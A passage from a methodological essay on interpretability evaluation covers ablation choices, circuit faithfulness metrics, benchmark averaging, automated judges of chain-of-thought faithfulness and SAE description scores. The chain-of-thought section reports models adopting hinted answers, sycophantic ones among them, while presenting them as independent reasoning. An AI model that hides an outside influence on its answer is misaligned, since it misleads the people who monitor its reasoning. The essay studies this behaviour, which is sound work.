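Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average by the model's average, which is equivalent to dividing the totals and gives 6 / 6.5 = 92%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the three gives (75 + 100 + 200) / 3 = 125%. The circuit therefore appears to fall slightly short of the model under the first method but to exceed it by a quarter under the second.

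The methods disagree because they weight the prompts differently. With Mᵢ for the full model's logit difference on prompt i and Cᵢ for the circuit's, the ratio of averages is

ΣCᵢ / ΣMᵢ = Σ wᵢ × (Cᵢ / Mᵢ), where wᵢ = Mᵢ / ΣMᵢ

The ratio of averages is therefore a weighted average of the single-prompt ratios, with each prompt weighted by the model's logit difference. In the example, the weights are 62%, 31% and 8%, while the average of ratios gives each prompt a third. The average of ratios is higher than the ratio of averages whenever a circuit does relatively better on prompts where the model only slightly prefers the right answer. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit by averaging the ratios, so that circuit must do relatively better on such prompts.

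Both methods are reasonable. The ratio of averages measures how much of the model's total preference for the right name the circuit reproduces. The average of ratios measures how much it reproduces on a typical prompt. Miller and colleagues consider this second measure more natural, but it becomes unreliable when the model's logit difference on some prompt is close to zero. In the next table, only the full model's value on the third prompt is changed. The last column shows the average after each ratio is clipped to between 0% and 100%, as Asiaee does.

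| Full model on prompt 3 | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Average of clipped ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 125% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 3,392% | 92% |
| −0.01 | 100% | −3,275% | 58% |

A change of 0.02 in one logit difference moves the average of ratios by more than 6,000 percentage points. Such extremes also occur in real data, where Miller and colleagues found single IOI prompts with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues traced extreme unfaithfulness scores to the same cause, near-zero denominators.

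Clipping removes the extreme values, but the same change of 0.02 still moves the clipped score from 92% to 58%, because the third ratio jumps from the upper limit to the lower one. Clipping also hides overshoot. A circuit that recovered 150% on every prompt would get a perfect score, so the clipped score would not show the main finding about the edges of the IOI circuit.

The ratio of averages is steadier here, but it can also fail. In their post, Miller and colleagues imagine a task on which the full model's difference is +1 or −1 almost equally often, averaging one billionth, while the circuit's is always 1. The ratio of averages is then one billion, and the average of ratios is close to zero. The ratio of averages is reliable on IOI because the model almost always scores the right name higher, but it would not be reliable on a task that the model gets right only slightly more often than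 wrong.

Neither average shows how faithful a circuit is on individual prompts. If a circuit recovers 20% of the model's logit difference on half the prompts and 180% on the other half, and the model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, both methods give 100%. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

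For the worst case, the gap in logits is more informative than the ratio, which would mostly reflect which prompt has the smallest denominator. In the three-prompt example, the circuit's average is 0.17 below the model's because the shortfall on the first prompt and the excess on the third partly cancel. The mean absolute gap is 0.5, and the largest is 1.

Papers also differ in what they count as zero. Wang and colleagues' percentage treats a logit difference of 0 as no recovery. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead subtracts the score of the model with every component ablated:

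faithfulness = E[m(C) − m(∅)] / E[m(M) − m(∅)]

The faithfulness score is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m is the performance measure, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. The score is a ratio of averages. It depends on the replacement value used for ablation, because that value affects the empty circuit's performance. In the sports task, the model has to choose among football, baseball and basketball. With everything mean-ablated, it is right about a third of the time, which is chance. With everything resampled, it is never right, because the replacement activations come from a player of a different sport. A circuit with 60% accuracy in a model with 100% accuracy would therefore score (60 − 33) / (100 − 33) = 40% against the mean-ablated baseline and 60% against the resampled one.

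### The true circuit in a compiled model

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues also tested two models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because the program is known, researchers can trace what each connection carries.

One of the models reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One edge runs from the input directly to the attention head that calculates the proportion. The head uses only the position of each letter from this edge, and each position has the same code in every sequence.

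Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation, even when the model, its program and the inputs are the same. Zero ablation deletes the position codes the edge carries and the model fails, so the edge counts as necessary. Resampling replaces the edge's activation with one from another sequence, which has identical position codes, so the model's behavior doesn't change and the edge counts as unnecessary.

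Conmy and colleagues used these models to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but all three methods searched by resampling or an approximation of it. The methods could therefore lose points for leaving out edges that have no effect under resampling. Suppose the reference circuit has four edges, one of which carries only constant information, which resampling leaves unchanged. A perfect resampling method would find the other three and be scored as missing a quarter of the circuit.

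When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling as the correct reference, all three methods recovered the circuits in both models perfectly. For two of the methods, they also switched from ablating nodes to ablating edges, so those improvements can't be attributed to the new reference alone. The third method, ACDC, already removed edges one at a time, so its result is the clearest evidence that the original reference was at fault.

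Benchmarks that use circuits from trained models have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Researchers often test a new method by how much of a published circuit, such as the IOI circuit, it recovers. A low score might mean that the method is poor or that the published circuit was found with a different ablation.

Matching the ablation would not fully solve this, because a task may have several equally good circuits. When Makou and colleagues repeated their search three times on new samples of the same kind of words, only 21–27% of the edges in the largest model appeared in all three circuits. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other samples as on its own. If one of the three were the benchmark's reference, the other two would score poorly. A fairer benchmark would score a method's circuit by how well it performs the task under a stated ablation, and report its overlap with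 the reference separately.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. In their example, someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that the next word is a name should use zero ablation, but someone who takes that decision for granted and only wants to know how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation.

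A commenter on Miller and colleagues' post objected that replacing a component's activations with their mean over ordinary web text would also remove the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise. The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged, because whatever those prompts have in common survives the ablation. The term "mean ablation" therefore doesn't fully describe a test unless the paper also describes the prompts.

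Another commenter argued that any sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and Miller and colleagues replied that this was their point. The argument holds for some choices. If a paper claims that a certain set of edges performs a task, the test should ablate all other edges. If the paper also claims that those edges matter only at certain positions, the test should ablate them at all other positions. By this standard, the tests behind the published scores for the IOI and docstring circuits examined looser claims than the papers made. Testing whether the model needs a component requires ablating that component, whatever the sufficiency score.

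The sports study shows that the meaning of an ablation result depends on the exact claim being tested. Resampling everything outside the circuit reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero, which would refute a claim that the circuit is sufficient. But Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not to identify a complete circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed with both mean and resampled values, which supports the narrower claim about where recall happens.

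Clarifying the question does less to settle the choice between mean and resampled values. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a circuit can pick the right name when the rest of the model has no information about which name is right. Both methods remove that information, but both have side effects. A mean can be an activation the model never produces on a real prompt. A resampled activation comes from a real prompt, but it pushes the model towards that prompt's answer. Averaging the results over many resampled prompts cancels some of this push, but it need not give the same answer as using a mean, as the −2 and +2 example showed.

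Results differ on which of the two methods gives the lower score. In Miller and colleagues' tests, it was usually resampling. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the reverse. In its early experiments, patching in activations from other prompts made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying on inspection. The study used mean ablation instead because it led to more complete circuits. The paper also acknowledges that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a component supposedly detects only whether a number is even, swapping in its activation from another even number should leave the output unchanged.

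A faithfulness score can also be misleading when a study uses the same ablation to find a circuit and to score it. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, points out that in a large model, a search can choose to ablate components whose missing contributions cancel. If one component adds 2 to the model's score for the right answer and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves that score unchanged, although the model uses both. The commenter suggests ablating components at random instead of all at once, which would break up such pairs. Scoring the finished circuit with a different replacement value could also expose some of these cancellations.

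When several methods are defensible, it matters whether the conclusion holds under all of them, and sometimes it does. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum, so that 2 + 2 becomes 5. Ablating the heads responsible lowered accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on normal addition to 100%, whether the ablation replaced their outputs with zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

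One method can also outscore another regardless of the ablation used, even when the individual scores change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by how likely they are to be backups in the IOI task. It scores each ranking by the probability that a true backup head ranks above another head, so chance is 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampling and 0.70 with random noise. The paper's own method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four, so it scores higher even if the two methods are compared using different ablations.

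*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of a fixed set of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct under every method.

Small effects are less likely to persist when the ablation method changes. Makou and colleagues also tested whether the edges found only with words of one frequency helped more with those words than with others. Under resampling, the advantage was 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Under zero ablation it was at most 0.012, and Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage was probably an artefact of resampling. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so there was little room for any difference to appear.

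Oskin guards against this problem by checking that the score rises as the test keeps more components, and disregards the test where it doesn't. Makou and colleagues also tried mean ablation, which disrupted the models less. The advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it was 0.05 to 0.07, at least twice as large as under resampling. The three ablations therefore don't settle whether these edges are slightly specialised.

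## Different metrics and judges for the same property

Two studies can test the same explanation on the same inputs, with the same ablation, and still report different faithfulness scores because they define faithfulness differently. Definitions can vary even within one benchmark. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores circuits by a ratio of logit differences. For claims about what a model computes internally, such as the digit it carries in a sum, it usually reports how often the model's output after an intervention matches the prediction. On the IOI task, it scores such claims by squared error, so a lower score is better.

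### Eight criteria in one form

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare criteria for explanations that account for a single prediction by pointing to parts of the input. An attribution gives each part, such as a word, a number for its importance. A rationale only selects a set of parts. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form:

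faithfulness = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′), e)], with x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the original input, and s is the model's score for its original answer. The distribution ν determines how the test alters x to get x′. The rule ℓ turns the model's scores on x and x′ into a mark for the explanation, and A combines the marks, usually by averaging them.

| Criterion | How the test alters the input | What earns a good mark |
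|---|---|---|
| Explanation infidelity | Makes changes of a chosen kind | The attributions predict the change in score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of parts | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Deletes the selected parts | The score drops a lot |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Replaces the top-ranked parts, a few more at each step | The score drops early |
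| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Adds noise to the top-ranked parts | The score changes a lot in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the selected parts | The score stays high |
| Insertion AUC | Restores the top-ranked parts, a few more at each step | The score recovers early |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Adds noise to all but the top-ranked parts | The score hardly changes |

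Metrics that look alike can disagree. Suppose that altering a top-ranked part of the input raises the model's score from 0.6 to 0.8. This contributes −0.2 to AOPC, which measures how far the score falls, but +0.2 to PGI, which measures the size of the change in either direction.

### Two criteria on a model with three inputs

A hypothetical spam filter adds 0.6 to a message's score if the message contains "free" or "prize" (or both), and 0.3 if it contains "urgent". A message with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation of this score selects the word "prize", and another selects "urgent".

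Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the selected word remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected word is deleted, so higher is better.

| Explanation | Score with only this word | Sufficiency | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "urgent" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Prize" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, but "urgent" is more faithful by comprehensiveness. Deleting "prize" changes nothing because "free" is still there and has the same effect, much as backup heads take over in the IOI circuit.

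The choice of alterations can reverse a ranking even within one criterion. Infidelity, for example, is the average squared error of an attribution's predicted change in score. Suppose one attribution gives "free", "prize" and "urgent" the values 0, 0 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 each. Suppose also that deleting the words one at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.3, and deleting all three together lowers it by 0.9. On the single-word deletions, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second has (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06. On the joint deletion, the first attribution predicts a drop of only 0.3, so its infidelity is 0.6² = 0.36, while the second has an infidelity of 0.

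Shanklin and colleagues give a similar example with four inputs and three explanations. A different explanation scores as the most faithful on each of three metrics (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness). Adding an input never lowers the model's score, so the metrics can disagree even on an ordinary model.

### Whether one criterion is right

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently. They also consider two other possible reasons, that researchers have rival theories of what faithfulness is or that they measure one agreed quantity with different errors. Measurement error can't explain the spam example, where every value is exact. And an explanation can only be accurate if it makes a definite claim, which the word "prize" alone does not. It could mean that the filter needed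 the word, which is false, or that the word was enough to produce most of the score, which is true.

On this view, researchers have to decide what they are claiming when they use an explanation for a particular purpose, and then test that claim. Looking for the most accurate metric won't settle the disagreement.

The argument depends partly on which criteria Shanklin and colleagues included. Their common form covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which excludes, for example, tests that retrain the model. They acknowledge that someone could reserve the word "faithful" for explanations that the model's internal computation runs through. That person might reject all eight criteria as indirect, and the disagreement would then be about the concept of faithfulness itself. This matters for circuits because researchers usually present them as descriptions of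 internal computation.

The case for preferring one criterion is strongest when the explanation has a known purpose. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants to explain the main reasons for the decision. These notices are meant partly to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a method called Baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among the factors. Each factor's share is its average effect when factors are switched from one profile to the other in every possible order.

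Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect into 2 points each, so a notice that gives the top two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much the score drops when each is corrected alone would serve this applicant better.

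That criterion fails in other cases. A lender might add a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one doesn't remove the penalty, so changing one factor at a time would assign no importance to either, as with "free" and "prize". The purpose of the notice is therefore a reason against Baseline Shapley in one case, but it doesn't provide a criterion that works in every case.

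Shanklin and colleagues also cite Jacovi and Goldberg's more general proposal that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes people take it to describe. The choice of criterion would then depend partly on how readers interpret the explanation. For example, if people who see "prize" conclude that the message would have passed without it, deletion is the right test.

### Three scores for the same circuits

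Studies of circuits also use several scores. Besides the logit difference, they use the probability difference, which subtracts the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w)), summed over all words w

Here p(w) is the full model's probability for word w and q(w) is the circuit's. KL is 0 if the two agree completely, and lower is better. These invented results show how the three scores can disagree on one IOI prompt with only three possible next words:

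| | Mary | John | them | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.109 |
| Circuit B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Circuit C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.124 |

If higher differences are better, circuit C scores best on logit difference, A on probability difference and B on KL. Only A gives the model's top answer, "Mary". Circuit B's output is very close to the model's, but the small change is enough to put "them" ahead of "Mary". Circuit C has the largest logit difference because it makes "John" very unlikely and the metric doesn't include "them".

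In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of conflict occurs. They ran each circuit once per test condition and calculated all three scores from the same outputs, so the circuits, prompts and interventions were identical for every score. As an independent measure they used Q, the share of answers on 100 new prompts for which the circuit matches the full model. For Greater-Than, any later year counts as correct. They always measured Q with resample ablation.

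They then compared pairs of circuits of equal size. A score F misranks a pair if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

where B is the circuit with better behaviour on the new prompts and W the one with worse behaviour. The misranking rate is the share of all compared pairs that the score misranks. Ties count as pairs but not as misrankings, so a score that chose at random would have a rate of at most about 50%.

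Geng and colleagues used two suites of tasks. The Human suite has four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym. InterpBench has ten small models trained to carry out known computations. For each task, Geng and colleagues ran four circuit-discovery methods with 30 seeds each and compared circuits found by the same method.

| | Human suite | InterpBench |
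|---|---|---|
| KL misranks, resample ablation | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| KL misranks, mean ablation | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| KL misranks, zero ablation | 41.2% | 28.9% |
| All three scores misrank, all ablations together | 8.5% | 6.7% |

Resample ablation gives the clearest evidence about the metric, because Q also uses resampling. The higher rates for mean and zero ablation reflect both the metric and the change of ablation. In the Human suite under resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the probability difference 17.6%, so both did about as well as KL.

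In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made their own circuits by replacing some components of known circuits with others. Across both suites, again with resampling, KL misranked 3.7% of pairs, the probability difference 5.2% and the logit difference 6.1%. The gap between 3.7% here and 18.0% among discovered circuits in the Human suite shows that the misranking rate depends on which circuits a study compares. Many of the edited circuits were badly damaged, which probably made them easy to tell from good ones.

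Many misrankings involve circuits that behave almost equally well. Across the 2,879 misrankings of edited circuits in the Human suite under resampling, the median loss from following KL was 1 percentage point of Q, or one prompt in 100. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse a gap that small. But in 333 of these misrankings, the loss was at least 5 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

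Q also reflects a choice about what a circuit should reproduce. A circuit that always gives the model's top answer but with the wrong confidence gets a perfect Q and a worse KL score. Someone studying how confident a model is in its answers might reasonably prefer KL. Geng and colleagues' results therefore show that faithfulness scores don't reliably indicate whether a circuit gives the same answers as the model, but not that circuits with a higher Q are closer to the model's real mechanism.

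They attribute the misrankings partly to ablation, which makes a circuit run on unusual inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and looked for ablated connections where restoring the original signals would correct the KL ranking. They found such connections for 96 pairs and confirmed each correction on new prompts. However, the search tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, so it could have succeeded often even if restoring signals merely reshuffled the rankings. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes a ranking worse.

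### Averaging over circuit sizes

A circuit's faithfulness usually depends on its size, which the researcher sets by choosing a cut-off for importance. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoids this choice by scoring a discovery method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. At each size k, faithfulness f(k) is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated and 1 if it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues then calculate two areas:

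CPR = ∫ f(k) dk
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for methods that find components that help with the task. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the model, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues use separate metrics because earlier papers used "faithfulness" for both goals. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size does better on CPR than one whose circuits have 0.9, but worse on CMD.

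Averaging over sizes stops a paper from reporting only the size at which its method looks best. It also removes the need to compare circuits found with different cut-offs. But the average gives large circuits most of the weight. Mueller and colleagues approximate the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which weights each size by its distance from its neighbours:

| Size of circuit (share of edges) | Share of the weight |
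|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (four sizes) | 1.4% |
| 2% and 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

Suppose method X finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size below 100% of the model's edges, while method Y's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% and 1 from 5% upwards. X has a CMD of 0.075 and Y has 0.034, so Y appears better, even though it finds nothing useful at the sizes where a circuit would be simple enough to study. The version of the IOI circuit that Geng and colleagues tested has 963 edges, roughly 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

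The weights also mean that a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model has a CMD of about 0.75, not 1. Random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small score 0.75. EAP-IG, which did best on average across the benchmark, scores 0.03 on the same task. The CMD leaves out the faithfulness at each size, which a reader interested in small circuits would still need.

These results date from April 2025, when the benchmark had four tasks and five models. Its public leaderboards accept new submissions, which Mueller and colleagues score on a private test set, so the ranking of methods may have changed since then.

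### Three judges of the same written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge the hint. A person or an automated judge then has to decide whether it does.

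Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic judges to the same 10,276 chains of thought. They came from 12 models with openly available weights, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions with five types of hint. Every case was one in which the model had changed its answer to match the hint. The judges were:

- a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested"
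- a pipeline that applied the patterns first and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer

The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4% for the patterns, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Sonnet, a spread of 12.9 points. The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet varied greatly with the type of hint:

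| Hint type | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Gap in points | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 | 0.42 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

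κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of cases. Given their overall rates, they would agree on 53.7% by chance, so κ is 0.028 / 0.463, or 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the pipeline judged the chain of thought faithful and Sonnet did not.

Two judges can produce similar rates and still disagree on many individual cases. For grader hints, the rates differed by 2.9 points, but the judges disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases, or 19%. The disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

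The overall gap also depends on how many cases of each type the sample contains. If all five types had equal weight, the gap between the pipeline and Sonnet would be 15.8 points instead of 12.9. In a study that used only grader hints, the choice of judge would seem to hardly matter.

Young traces most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. A model might write that the professor suggested B, then work through the chemistry and write that it also arrived at B. The text patterns match the mention and classify the response as faithful. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the response presents the answer as the result of independent work.

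The model had given a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have worked independently is probably misleading, which supports Sonnet's verdict. But a person who monitors models for outside influence may only need the chain of thought to mention the hint. Young doesn't claim that any of the judges is correct, and the study has no human labels to check them against. None of the judges can tell whether the model's internal computation used the hint.

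Changing the judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). Each model's rate also covers only the questions on which that model followed the hint, so a difference between two models' rates can reflect different mixes of hints as well as different tendencies to disclose them.

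Young's overall rate for the text patterns is doubtful, because the results by model average to about 74.4% but the results by type of hint average to 81.9%, although both cover the same cases. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 12.9-point spread between the pipeline and Sonnet. However, depending on which average is right, the panel of language models seems to add either about 8 points to the patterns' rate or less than 1.

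Young recommends that papers publish the judge's full instructions and report a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. Mentioning a hint and depending on it are different things, so the range shouldn't be read as a margin of error around one true rate. Reporting two labelled rates would be more informative.

### Automatic descriptions of SAE features

Researchers also use language models to describe SAE features and to score the descriptions. An explainer model reads text on which a feature fires strongly and writes a short description, then a scorer model tries to predict from the description where the feature fires. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on the procedure. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger language model, and four scores:

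- **Simulation:** the correlation between the feature's actual activations and the scorer's predictions.
- **Detection:** how well the scorer separates passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it doesn't.
- **Fuzzing:** how well the scorer tells whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity:** how far the passages that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that fit the description.

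They varied the body of text (the corpus), the random draw of example passages, the explainer model and the wording of the description, one at a time. For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score under one version reveals almost nothing about its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

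| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Scores depend most on the corpus and on which examples are drawn from it. Rewording a description changes fuzzing scores but mostly leaves simulation, detection and purity scores unchanged, which suggests that those three depend on the description's meaning. Some sensitivity to the corpus is reasonable, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, and specialised features are less likely to explain that change.

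van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the total variance each choice explains. The draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and for 67% and 62% of the variance in purity on the two models. The type of SAE never accounted for more than 11%. In that case, detection on Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50%.

Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are rough because they did not test every combination of choices. Their formula for the analysis also assigns each draw a single effect shared by all features. It has no separate term for one feature's score rising while another's falls, although the ICCs suggest that most of the instability is of this kind.

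### Stable averages over unstable features

Average scores can hide this instability. Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with one draw of examples and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 with another. The average is 0.6 both times, but the best feature in the first draw is the worst in the second. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores for the four corpora were between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ICC was only 0.15.

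Unstable scores are a serious problem for anyone who uses them to choose features for closer study. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features under different draws, and for simulation, detection and purity the lists overlapped about as much as random lists would. Reading the descriptions would not reveal this instability, because they stayed similar in meaning even when the scores changed.

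Comparisons of whole SAEs depend on average scores, so the problem is less serious for them than the ICCs suggest. If random draws independently move each feature's score by 0.2 in either direction, the average over 250 features moves by only about 0.013. But the average can move much more when the corpus changes. Average simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus, so two papers with different corpora could report a large difference between identical SAEs. It would be safer to compare SAEs scored in the same way.

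The choice of score can change the conclusion. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka and Standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, a small to medium difference, but by only 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing.

### The stability check and the reporting checklist

van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before interpreting description scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one thing, preferably the draw of examples, which is cheap to repeat and often the least stable. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. None of the four scores reaches an ICC of 0.5 when the draw or the corpus changes, on either model.

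An ICC also depends on how much the features differ from one another. If the variance in scores is 0.01 within features and 0.01 between them, the ICC is 0.5. If a more varied set of features raises the between-feature variance to 0.09 and the within-feature variance stays the same, the ICC is 0.9. A study could therefore pass an ICC threshold by sampling a wider mix of features, without making its scores any more precise.

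The requirement for overlap is easy to meet. The chance level for the Jaccard index between two lists of k features from a pool of N is about

k / (2N − k)

For lists of 10 from a pool of 250, the chance level is 10/490, or 0.02. Two lists that share only one feature have an index of 1/19, or 0.05, which is more than twice the chance level, so they would pass. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the thresholds as minimum conditions, and anyone who plans to study particular features should require much more overlap.

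Their reporting checklist has five entries:

- the corpus, with its name, size and subject matter
- the number of example passages and the method of selecting them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer model
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist has no entry for the scorer model or its instructions. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed in their experiments and acknowledge that changing it can affect the scores. Young's results on written reasoning show that changing the judge can have a large effect, so a paper should also report the scorer and its full instructions.

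## Which observations are independent

The width of a study's error bars depends on how many independent observations it has, which can be far fewer than the rows in its data. Counting dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a simulated network that delivers a million packets in one run. All the packets share one network layout, one record of device movement and one random seed, so a second run could give quite different delays. Krishnamachari recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new conditions, summarising each draw in one number, and calculating the error bar from those numbers.

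Interpretability data have similar groupings:

| Observations | What they share | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one prompt | the sentence and its topic | prompt |
| Prompts from one template | wording and grammar | template |
| Heads in one model | the model's training run | trained model |
| Features in one SAE | the SAE's initial weights and training data | SAE training run |
| Pairs of runs with a run in common | that run | run |

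### Prompts from the same template

Prompts built from the same template tend to get similar scores. The correlation within a group, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between groups. If the variance is 0.03 between templates and 0.07 within them, ρ is 0.3.

Suppose each group has m observations, each with variance σ². The variance of a group's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

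Independent observations would give only the first term. The second comes from the correlations between members of the group. Dividing the whole expression by the first term gives the design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 300 prompts from 15 templates, m is 20 prompts per template. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 300 prompts therefore give about as much information as 45 independent ones (300 / 6.7), and the true standard error is 2.6 times the naive one (√6.7).

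More prompts from the same templates add very little, while more templates help a lot. The table keeps ρ at 0.3:

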